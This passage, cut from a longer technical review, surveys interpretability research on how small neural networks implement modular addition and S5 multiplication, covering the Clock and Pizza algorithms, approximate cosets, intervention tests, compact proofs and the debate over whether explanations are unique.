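| 16, 30 and 56 | 3 | 82 and 98 | 2.359 | 0.641 |

Adding frequency 30 puts 83 and 97 well behind, because they score only 0.63 at that frequency. The lead is more than 400 times larger with three of the 56 frequencies than with one.

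### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can use the same waves in a different way. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, which adds the two embeddings together. They concluded that the transformer with ordinary attention used the Fourier algorithm, which they named Clock. The one with constant attention used a method they named Pizza.

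Both methods start by placing a and b on a circle. Clock adds their angles, which requires multiplication. Pizza takes the midpoint of the two points. On a twelve-hour clock, hours 7 and 8 are at 210° and 240°, so their midpoint lies in the direction 225°. The midpoint of hours 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, 45°. Both pairs add up to 3 on the clock, and all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. Doubling either direction gives the angle of hour 3, because 45° becomes 90° and 225° becomes 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°.

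The network can double an angle using absolute values, which ReLUs compute easily. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is within about 0.17 of cos 2t. Applying this to the midpoint's two coordinates, and again after turning the axes by 45°, gives approximate values for the cosine and sine of the doubled angle. The logit of c is then approximately

|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 7 + 8, but only 0.26 for 5 + 10, which has the same answer. For opposite hours, such as 2 and 8, the midpoint is the centre, so the method fails. No two points are exactly opposite modulo 59, but the factor still falls to 0.027 for the worst pairs. Different frequencies have different worst pairs, so a network can compensate by using several frequencies.

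Zhong and colleagues also found a second kind of compensation. The constant-attention network had additional circles at twice the main frequencies, which contribute

−cos(ω(a − b)) · cos(ω(a + b − c)).

This raises the correct answer's logit when the inputs are nearly opposite and lowers it when they are close together. It equals a function of a and c plus a function of b and c, so the network can compute it without a ReLU.

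Three measurements separate the two example networks:

| Measurement | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| accuracy with the embeddings cut down to three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. Under Pizza, changing either embedding moves the midpoint in the same way, so the responses match. Under Clock, they generally differ because the effect of changing one factor in a product depends on the other factor. Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct answer's logits among pairs with the same a − b, divided by the spread among all pairs. A low value means the logits depend strongly on a − b, as expected under Pizza.

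Zhong and colleagues also compared the two formulas with the constant-attention network's logits. When they kept one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%.

They then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. Networks switched from Pizza to Clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. However, the comparison includes only the 34% of one-layer transformers that had circular embeddings.

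Knowing which irreps a network uses therefore does not determine which algorithm it runs. Clock and Pizza can use the same frequencies and embeddings but differ in their intermediate steps and in which inputs give the least confident outputs. Pizza also lacks the bi-equivariance that GCR and the ρ-set circuit have, because its logit depends on a − b as well as a + b − c. Adding the same number to a and c leaves a + b − c unchanged but changes a − b, and therefore the logit.

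### Are Clock and Pizza really different?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two kinds of transformer use the same algorithm. They examined the pre-activations, which are the inputs to the ReLUs. In every architecture they studied, a typical neuron in the first hidden layer has the pre-activation

cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + ψ),

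where φ and ψ are its phases. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the layer receives only the sum of the two points on the circle, as in Pizza. If they vary independently, it receives both points separately.

In the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, the pre-activations formed a filled disc, just as in the Pizza network. They would have formed a circle if attention had already added the angles. Two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance in both networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained hundreds of networks of each kind and found very similar phases in the two types of transformer. They conclude that Clock does not occur naturally.

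This is good evidence against the version of Clock in which attention does the multiplication, but weaker evidence that the whole computation is the same. The sum of two points on a circle determines both points, up to their order, unless they are opposite, so later steps could still remove most of the dependence on a − b. They apparently do in the published Clock network, since its distance irrelevance is 0.85 despite the disc.

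How much the two types of transformer differ also depends on which property is compared. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, they differ by only 0.03 in their phases but by 0.78 in gradient symmetricity. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call the second difference very strong, though they note that neither of the older measures separates the two types in every case. They also found that a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks respond directly to a + b, and suggest that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity.

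Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Zhong and colleagues define Pizza by how the logits depend on a − b, since the circuit that produces this dependence can vary. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare the geometry of the hidden layer, and two networks can match in one of these respects but differ in the other.

Neither paper fully explains the ReLU layer. *The Clock and the Pizza* gives a simple circuit for doubling an angle but reports that trained networks use more complicated ones. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling only by listing the layer's outputs for every possible input.

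### Multiplying by averaging

The dispute over S5 centres on simple networks that concatenate the two embeddings instead of adding them. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained networks of this type on addition modulo 59, the phases φ and ψ varied separately, and the logits did not depend on a − b as they do in the Pizza algorithm.

Such networks can produce the Clock formula without any neuron multiplying two numbers. Suppose a neuron with the pre-activation above has the output weight cos(ωc + φ + ψ), and its phases are random. Shifting a random phase by ωa or ωb does not change its distribution, so the neuron's average contribution depends on a, b and c only through a + b − c. It works out as

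(4/3π²) · cos(ω(a + b − c)),

or about 0.135 times the Clock score. Each neuron also contributes unwanted terms, but these cancel when there are many neurons. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of these neurons grows.

The ρ-set circuit of Wu and colleagues has the same weights. The simple networks have too few neurons to cover all the circuit's pairs of vectors on C₁₁₃, but random phases amount to a sample of these pairs. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, measured how large a sample is needed for addition modulo 97. With random phases and frequencies spread evenly over the full range, networks reached 75% accuracy with 128 neurons, 98% with 256 and 99.99% with 512. So a cyclic group does not require covering every pair.

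This offers an answer to GCR's open question of how ReLUs could multiply matrices. A layer of ReLUs can approximate the product of 2 × 2 rotation matrices by averaging. The result supports GCR's description of what the network computes, but individual neurons do not carry out the products in GCR's second step.

Swaroop also found that in ReLU networks trained on addition modulo 97, most neurons had input weights close to a square wave, with one value on half of the circle and another on the other half. A square wave has about 81% of its variance at its main frequency and the rest at odd multiples of that frequency, so these neurons are not purely irrep-sparse. The shape may be an adaptation to ReLUs. In networks that Swaroop built by hand, square input weights gave higher accuracy than cosine weights when the activations were ReLUs, but lower accuracy when the activations were squared.

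### Approximate cosets

A neuron that has one value on half the circle and another on the rest responds to many elements in nearly the same way, much as a coset neuron does. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) uses this resemblance to extend the coset account to groups such as C₁₁₃.

Their definition starts from the order in which a wave visits the elements. For a frequency k that shares no factor with n, the step size s is the number for which k × s leaves remainder 1 on division by n. An approximate coset is a run of elements separated by steps of s:

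c − is, …, c − s, c, c + s, …, c + js,

where i and j set how far the run extends in each direction.

In C₇, which has no useful subgroups either, frequency 3 has step size 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves remainder 1. Starting from 0 and repeatedly adding 5 gives the order in this table:

| Element | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
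| Value of the wave | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

The wave is positive on 2, 0 and 5, which are neighbours on the circle at frequency 3. They form an approximate coset around 0, though they are not exactly equivalent. If k shares a factor with n, the wave has exactly the same value on some elements, which form a true coset, as hours 0, 3, 6 and 9 do at frequency 4 on the clock.

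Steps add in the same way as elements, so if a and b are each one step from 0 in the same direction, a + b is two steps from 0. A neuron that responds to inputs near 0 can therefore raise the logits of answers near 0. McCracken and colleagues state as a theorem that first-layer neurons activate on an approximate coset containing the correct answer.

The match is much looser than with exact cosets. Suppose a neuron uses the values in the table for a, b and c. For 0 + 1, its pre-activation is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, so it is active, but its output weight for the correct answer is −0.90, so it slightly lowers that answer's logit. Unlike an exact coset neuron, such a neuron favors the correct answer only on average, and other neurons have to correct its errors.

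### The Chinese Remainder Theorem

If n is a product of numbers with no common factors, the Chinese Remainder Theorem lets us split a calculation modulo n into smaller ones. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, and the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 modulo 7 and remainder 10 modulo 13 is 10. The numbers that meet each condition form a coset, and the answer is the one number in both cosets.

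McCracken and colleagues propose that networks follow an approximate version of this. Each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and adding the scores gives the element that the approximate cosets share. In the C₁₁₃ example above, frequency 16 hardly distinguishes 83, 90 and 97, but the other frequencies separate them.

They originally expected networks to use the exact theorem when n is composite. Among 5,000 networks trained on addition modulo 66, they found a preference for frequencies that give exact cosets, which supports the idea. But networks often learned only one such frequency alongside others that gave no exact cosets, and the two kinds of neuron behaved alike. This led them to the approximate version of the theorem.

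Their main evidence is that single waves describe the neurons well across architectures, depths and training settings. In simple networks with up to four hidden layers, they replaced every neuron's pre-activations with fitted waves and kept 100% accuracy in a large share of the settings they tried. In transformers, layers after the first also needed terms in a + b. But accuracy alone is weak evidence of the waves' shape, because accuracy was still 99.96% when Swaroop replaced the nearly square weights of trained networks with cosines.

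### How many frequencies should a network use?

The exact theorem splits n into at most about log n parts, and McCracken and colleagues predict that networks need a similar number of frequencies. They model the logits as a sum of m cosines with random frequencies and ask when the correct answer leads every wrong one by more than δm. By their estimate, this happens with probability at least ρ (here a probability, not a representation) if

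m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.156, this simplifies to m > ln n, or about 4.7 frequencies for n = 113 and 8.5 for n = 4,999. The constants depend on ρ and δ, and the derivation uses approximations, so the predicted growth rate is more reliable than the exact number of frequencies.

McCracken and colleagues tested simple networks up to n = 4,999 and transformers up to n = 4,013, and the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically, as predicted. But the model behind the prediction is a sum of cos(ω(a + b − c)) terms, which is also the GCR score. Logarithmic growth therefore supports the view that networks add up a few frequencies, but it doesn't specifically support the coset interpretation.

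Networks with one hidden layer, one-hot inputs and no trainable embedding are a clear exception. They used nearly all of the roughly n/2 frequencies, as in the maximum-margin solution of Morwani and colleagues. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer sharply reduced the number. This fits the suggestion that weight decay on separate embeddings favours solutions with few dimensions, at least for cyclic groups, but McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why the number falls.

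### Does a more abstract description settle the disagreement?

McCracken and colleagues present the approximate theorem as an abstract algorithm that different circuits can carry out in different ways. On this view, Clock and Pizza are two versions of one method, and the coset circuits in S5 belong to the same family. They conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets.

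Describing an algorithm abstractly is reasonable in itself, because two programs can sort a list by the same method even if their machine code differs. The description is informative if it rules out other methods that would also solve the task.

The definition of an approximate coset rules out very little. It allows i and j to be as large as n, so a run can cover the whole group, which always includes the correct answer. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoidal neuron satisfies their theorem. For cyclic groups, the claim that neurons use approximate cosets therefore adds almost nothing to the claim that each neuron uses one frequency, which both sides already accepted. A network that implemented GCR exactly, with the same waves in its first layer, would also count as using approximate cosets.

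A stricter definition could make the claim testable, for example by limiting the length of the run or requiring a neuron to be nearly constant on it. Swaroop's square-wave neurons might meet the second condition, but cosine neurons would not. The proposal also specifies a logarithmic number of frequencies. That would be a restriction, but networks without embeddings do not meet it, so either those networks use a different algorithm or the number of frequencies is not part of the definition.

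The link to the Chinese Remainder Theorem is also weakest for groups like C₁₁₃, where an approximate version is most needed. Marchetti and colleagues cite the theorem as a way to simplify modular addition by breaking up the group, but C₁₁₃ cannot be broken up this way. Its frequencies all describe the same full circle in different orders, and none of them gives an exact solution to a smaller problem.

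The abstract account supports weak universality, since networks with different designs use the same family of waves. Chughtai and colleagues had already reached that conclusion using representations instead of cosets. The account does not restore strong universality, because the frequencies still vary between runs. It also leaves out differences that affect behaviour. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. Predicting which additions a damaged network will get wrong therefore requires knowing whether it has the Pizza or the Clock circuit.

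## Which tests can tell a correct account from an incorrect one?

A network that adds modulo a prime number cannot be using exact cosets, so it can serve as a control. If an experiment seems to support the coset account even on such a network, the same result on S5 is poor evidence for cosets. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with a series of interventions, in which they changed part of a trained network and saw whether its performance changed as the account predicted. Wu and colleagues ran the control check on these interventions.

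### Interventions on networks without cosets

Wu and colleagues trained 128 networks on C₅₃, the group of addition modulo the prime number 53. They then made the same changes that Stander and colleagues had made to 128 networks trained on S5:

| Change | S5 accuracy | S5 loss | C₅₃ accuracy | C₅₃ loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| swap the two embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
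| reverse the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| reverse the sign of the left one only | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

The C₅₃ networks trained for fewer steps, so their loss was higher before any changes, but each change had the same kind of effect in both groups.

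The sign reversals show why these interventions cannot detect cosets, since coset neurons and the waves in a cyclic group lead to the same prediction. In a coset neuron, the two inputs cancel when the product lies in the neuron's coset. Reversing one input destroys the cancellation and reversing both preserves it, which matches the S5 results. In a cyclic group, reversing a wave's sign shifts its phase by half a turn, and each candidate's score depends on the sum of the neuron's two input phases. Reversing both inputs therefore leaves the score unchanged. Reversing only one flips the score's sign, so the correct answer gets the lowest logit instead of the highest, which is why accuracy falls to 0%, below the 2% expected from random guessing.

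The explanations for the other changes are also general. In both groups, the neurons together behave roughly as if each computed half the absolute value of its input, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value roughly doubles the logits. Doubling the logits lowers the loss of any network that is already almost always right. Swapping the embeddings should ruin any S5 network, since ab and ba usually differ. It also ruins the C₅₃ networks, even though order does not matter in C₅₃, because each embedding passes through weights that training had fitted to the other.

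Wu and colleagues conclude that interventions like these can provide strong evidence against an account but only weak evidence for it. If reversing both signs had severely reduced the S5 networks' accuracy, that would have counted against the coset account. The account passed this test, but that does little to support it, because a network that uses a different algorithm passes too.

A more discriminating intervention would change what an account does not specify. Under the coset account, a neuron's output weights must be lower inside its coset than outside, but their exact values are not specified. If the account were complete, the network should keep working with any output weights that meet this condition. Nobody can test all such weights, but the worst case can be calculated.

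### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed such a test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation than running the network on every input. Where the explanation is incomplete, the proof assumes the worst case.

They tried this on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers. Checking every input took roughly 140 trillion operations and gave the true accuracy, 99.92% on average. A proof that used a small part of their explanation took about 34 million operations and guaranteed 95.3%. Proofs that relied on the whole explanation needed only a few million, but the best of them guaranteed about 70%. Some of these proofs replaced a matrix in the network with a simpler one, and the guarantee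 tended to be higher when the simpler matrix was a closer match, so the size of the guarantee gives some indication of how faithful an explanation is.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to S5 in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network from the explanation. For the ρ-set account, this means assigning an irrep and a pair of vectors to each neuron and replacing its weights with the exact values from the ρ-set circuit.
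2. Find a lower bound on the idealised network's margin.
3. For each pair of inputs, find an upper bound on how much of that margin the real network could lose. This is the largest possible difference between the two networks' logits for any wrong answer, plus the amount by which the real network's logit for the correct answer falls short.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible loss. Their share of all 14,400 pairs is the guaranteed accuracy.

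For example, suppose the correct answer scores 10 higher than any other in the idealised network. If the real network could lose at most 6 of this lead on some pair of inputs, its answer for that pair must be correct. If it could lose up to 12, its answer may still be correct, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

The guarantee is valid even if the explanation is false. A false explanation usually produces an idealised network that is very different from the real one, so the possible loss in step 3 is large and the guaranteed accuracy is low. So researchers cannot get a high guarantee by describing a network too favourably.

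The reduction in computation comes from steps 2 and 3. Running the network on the whole table takes about 128 × 120³, or 221 million, multiplications in the output layer. The ρ-set circuit has the same margin for every pair of inputs, so step 2 needs only one pair. In step 3, the effect of errors in the output weights is a sum over the 128 neurons of each weight's error times the neuron's output. This sum cannot exceed the Euclidean length of the vector of errors times that of the vector of outputs. The program can compute these lengths separately instead of calculating 120 logits for every pair. The computation then grows with the square of the group's size instead of its cube.

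### The guarantees for S5

Wu and colleagues computed guarantees for 100 networks trained on S5:

| Method | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| run every pair of inputs | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| ρ-set proof, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-set proof, the 55 networks without known departures | 91.7% | not given separately |
| coset proof | 0% | not given |

The guarantees averaged 50.4%, but most were close to either 100% or 0%. The ρ-set proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. All of these are among the 55 that fit the ρ-set account, because those 55 averaged 91.7% and so contribute almost the entire overall average (0.55 × 91.7% is 50.4%). The other 45 networks, which depart from the account, received practically no guarantee. Wu and colleagues discovered that their account was incomplete when they tried and failed to prove guarantees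 for such networks.

For the coset proof, Wu and colleagues replaced each neuron's input weights with their averages over cosets and assumed the worst case for everything the coset account leaves unspecified. The idealised networks still had positive margins, but the possible reduction in margin was much larger. The coset account also omits the constant that these networks add to each logit. They therefore trained further networks without it, but the guaranteed accuracy was still 0%.

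They warn that a failed guarantee is not strong evidence against an account. Turning an informal explanation into a proof requires choices, and theirs may have been more pessimistic than necessary. Also, the ρ-set circuit is itself a coset circuit with more of its weights specified, so adding those specifications to the coset account would allow the same proof and the same guarantee. The 0% result is therefore evidence that the coset account is incomplete, not that it is wrong.

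GCR is no better as a basis for a proof. It does not specify how the ReLUs multiply matrices, so it provides no idealised hidden layer to compare with the real one. Wu and colleagues report that they could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

The time saving is smaller than it looks, because the 0.75 seconds do not include finding the explanation. The least reliable part of that search is grouping the neurons' vectors into clusters. Wu and colleagues ran the search several times for each network and kept the explanation with the highest guaranteed accuracy. The repeated runs take more time but do not make the guarantees less valid. Two attempts to guarantee a low loss instead of a high accuracy failed, so the proofs do not establish how confident the networks are.

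*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general way to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, wherever it came from. But the method is harder to use on larger networks. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. This problem is mostly absent in the S5 networks because they have only one hidden layer and the proof treats the embeddings and the hidden layer's weights as a single table.

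### Two groups with the same character table

For the LessWrong experiment, Brook looked for a pair of groups on which the two accounts might make different predictions, and chose a dihedral and a dicyclic group with the same character table. Any difference between the trained networks must therefore come from something that characters do not capture.

Brook trained a small transformer on each group with 138 seeds, using 40% of the multiplication table. Each seed determined both the starting weights and the training pairs. The dihedral group was easier to learn:

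| | Dihedral | Dicyclic |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that generalised | 129 of 138 | 112 of 138 |
| Median steps to generalise | 18,500 | 37,700 |
| Networks that never got past memorisation | 0 | 17 |

Neither account predicts this difference, because both describe the finished network, not how long it takes to form. The delay seems to involve the dicyclic group's 13 quaternionic irreps. In 94 of the 105 runs where both groups generalised, these irreps formed no earlier than the real two-dimensional ones. The difference may also depend on the network's size, since the two groups took about equally long in networks four times as wide, though Brook ran only four seeds for each.

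In the test for cosets, the linear probes often reached 100% accuracy but on average did no better than the reference built from the four or five irreps each network concentrated on. Brook repeated the comparison on networks with one hidden layer and no attention, which are closer to those of Stander and colleagues. Averaged over 31 seeds, the probes beat the reference by 0.019 on the dihedral group, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. Brook notes that a larger experiment of this kind could still find a coset signal.

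Coset circuits would also produce this null result. The test is weaker still because it covered only normal subgroups, which the disputed S5 circuits do not use. The seven normal subgroups that Brook tested, which exclude the whole group and the identity alone, have the same sizes in both groups. Of the dihedral group's 53 subgroups of order 2, 52 contain a reflection and none of those is normal, so the probes left out the subgroups that distinguish the two groups.

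The normal subgroups are still relevant, because a network could in principle multiply using only their cosets. Each group has a normal subgroup of 4 elements and another of 13, which share only the identity, so a product is uniquely determined by which coset of each subgroup contains it.

Removing part of a network's representation would test this possibility directly. Functions on the cosets of the seven normal subgroups occupy 56 of the 104 available dimensions. If a network failed without the other 48, it could not be relying on these cosets alone, though it could be if it still worked. Brook could not run this ablation because the transformers store only 64 numbers at each position, and the directions that separate the cosets fill all 64 dimensions, leaving nothing else to remove. In a network four times as wide, these directions fill 96 of 256 dimensions, so the test is possible.

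The experiment is Brook's first in mechanistic interpretability and covers only one pair of groups. Brook also notes that the measurements are correlational, so they show what information is present in a network but not what the network uses.

*Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026) used probes on a wider range of groups and compared real subgroups with random subsets. The probes generally detected the subgroups better than the random subsets, but they performed close to chance on some networks that multiplied accurately. In S5, the paper tested the subgroup A5. A positive result there would confirm the sign circuit but would not help decide how networks use the standard irrep.

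### Do the intermediate steps match?

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four conditions, which they call axioms, for comparing an explanation with a network step by step. The researcher must first supply two translations, one from the network's activity into the explanation's terms and one back again. Each condition then has an error rate, the share of inputs on which it fails:

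| Condition | What it checks |
|---|---|
| component equivalence | whether one step of the explanation matches the same step in the network |
| prefix equivalence | whether all the steps up to that point match when run together |
| component replaceability | whether the final answer stays the same when one step of the explanation replaces the network's |
| prefix replaceability | whether it stays the same when all the steps up to that point do |

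The prefix conditions matter because small errors in separate steps can add up.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the conditions to the Fourier algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found for addition modulo 113. The algorithm's second step, which computes the sine and cosine of the combined angle, is the abelian version of the disputed matrix multiplication. The result depended on how closely the numbers had to agree. When Palumbo and colleagues counted two intermediate results as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed, they found no mismatches, and the 95% upper limit on the error rate was 0.000335. When they required agreement to one decimal place, the error rate for the second step was 1.

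The same choice would arise in S5. Chughtai and colleagues say that the ReLUs multiply matrices only approximately, and only a lenient standard would accept this approximation. But that standard would probably also accept a coset circuit as matrix multiplication, because a linear translation can recover the matrix ρ(ab) from the circuit's hidden layer.

Another of their examples shows that tests of the final answer can favour the worse description of a network's internal steps. They compared two explanations of the same neurons in a transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. The simpler explanation had an error rate of 30.9% against the neurons' activity, and the more detailed one had 18.2%. But when they replaced the neurons with each explanation, the simpler one changed only 0.29% of the transformer's answers, while the more detailed one changed 1.28%.

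### Is there only one correct explanation?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether the usual tests can single out one explanation. They trained networks so small that the researchers could list a large share of the possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

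In this network, 85 different sub-networks computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had, on average, about 536 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, which gave 45,543 explanations in total. Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for each in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from sub-networks, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms.

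The sign circuit in S5 also computes an XOR, since a product is odd when exactly one of its factors is odd. Tests on the whole group are much more demanding. XOR has four possible inputs, while the S5 table has 14,400 entries and 120 possible answers, so an incorrect explanation has many more chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this idea by training one network on several logic gates at once: the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. Even so, GCR and the coset account each passed most of the S5 tests in the papers that proposed them.

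Experts may disagree about what a network has learned partly because of how they look for explanations. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) cites the S5 dispute as an example of such disagreement. It adds that researchers in such studies already knew a solution to the task and looked for evidence that the network had learned it. If the tests are too lenient, this approach can find evidence for more than one known solution. Wu and colleagues instead found the ρ-sets by looking for patterns in the neurons' matrices, without starting from a complete algorithm.

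The problem also occurs in larger networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds circuits with different structures but the same function in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a language model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. It also finds that two standard ablations, setting neurons to zero and replacing their activity with activity from other inputs, give completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Ablation results on group networks could likewise depend on what researchers substitute for the part they remove.

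He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Same behavior, different mechanism* that a finite experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism only if its results differ measurably from those it would give under any mechanism that makes the claim false. The smaller the difference, the more trials the experiment needs. Accuracy alone is often not enough to establish such a claim. They trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a string of binary digits contained an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of hidden units that could carry the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

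In the S5 dispute, researchers can inspect every weight and run every input, but it is hard to decide what would make each claim false. The claim that the network multiplies matrices has no agreed test, because its supporters allow approximate multiplication without saying how approximate it can be. A more exact claim is easier to refute. For example, the logits of the two transformers that used a single irrep were enough to rule out exact GCR in those networks.

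Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not always be necessary, since several may serve equally well if the purpose is to predict or control a network's behaviour. By that standard, GCR is good enough to predict that an S5 network will answer correctly, but not to predict which wrong answers the network will score highest, because GCR gives the same score to every answer one swap away from the correct one.

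### Do two networks use the same algorithm?

Testing weak universality requires deciding whether two networks share an algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to do this without first identifying the algorithm. They create variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task, and measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's internal activity into another's. The score is near 1 if a network's variants resemble the other network as closely as they resemble the network they came from, and near 0 if they clearly resemble the network they came from more.

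Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on networks whose algorithms they knew. They built by hand six transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, and generated 100 variants of each. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two checked for duplicates by counting. Variants with the same algorithm had high scores with one another. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms.

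The method would probably not settle the dispute over S5, because its measure of similarity ignores linear changes of coordinates. Apart from a constant, the 25 coset facts about ab and the 16 entries of its standard matrix differ only by such a change, so a layer that stored one would look almost the same as a layer that stored the other. The method would also tend to treat two networks that ran the same algorithm on different irreps as using different algorithms. For example, the functions that make up the standard and standard-sign irreps are orthogonal, so no linear transformation of one network's ρ(ab) entries can produce the other's. Chughtai and colleagues regard this variation as consistent with weak universality.
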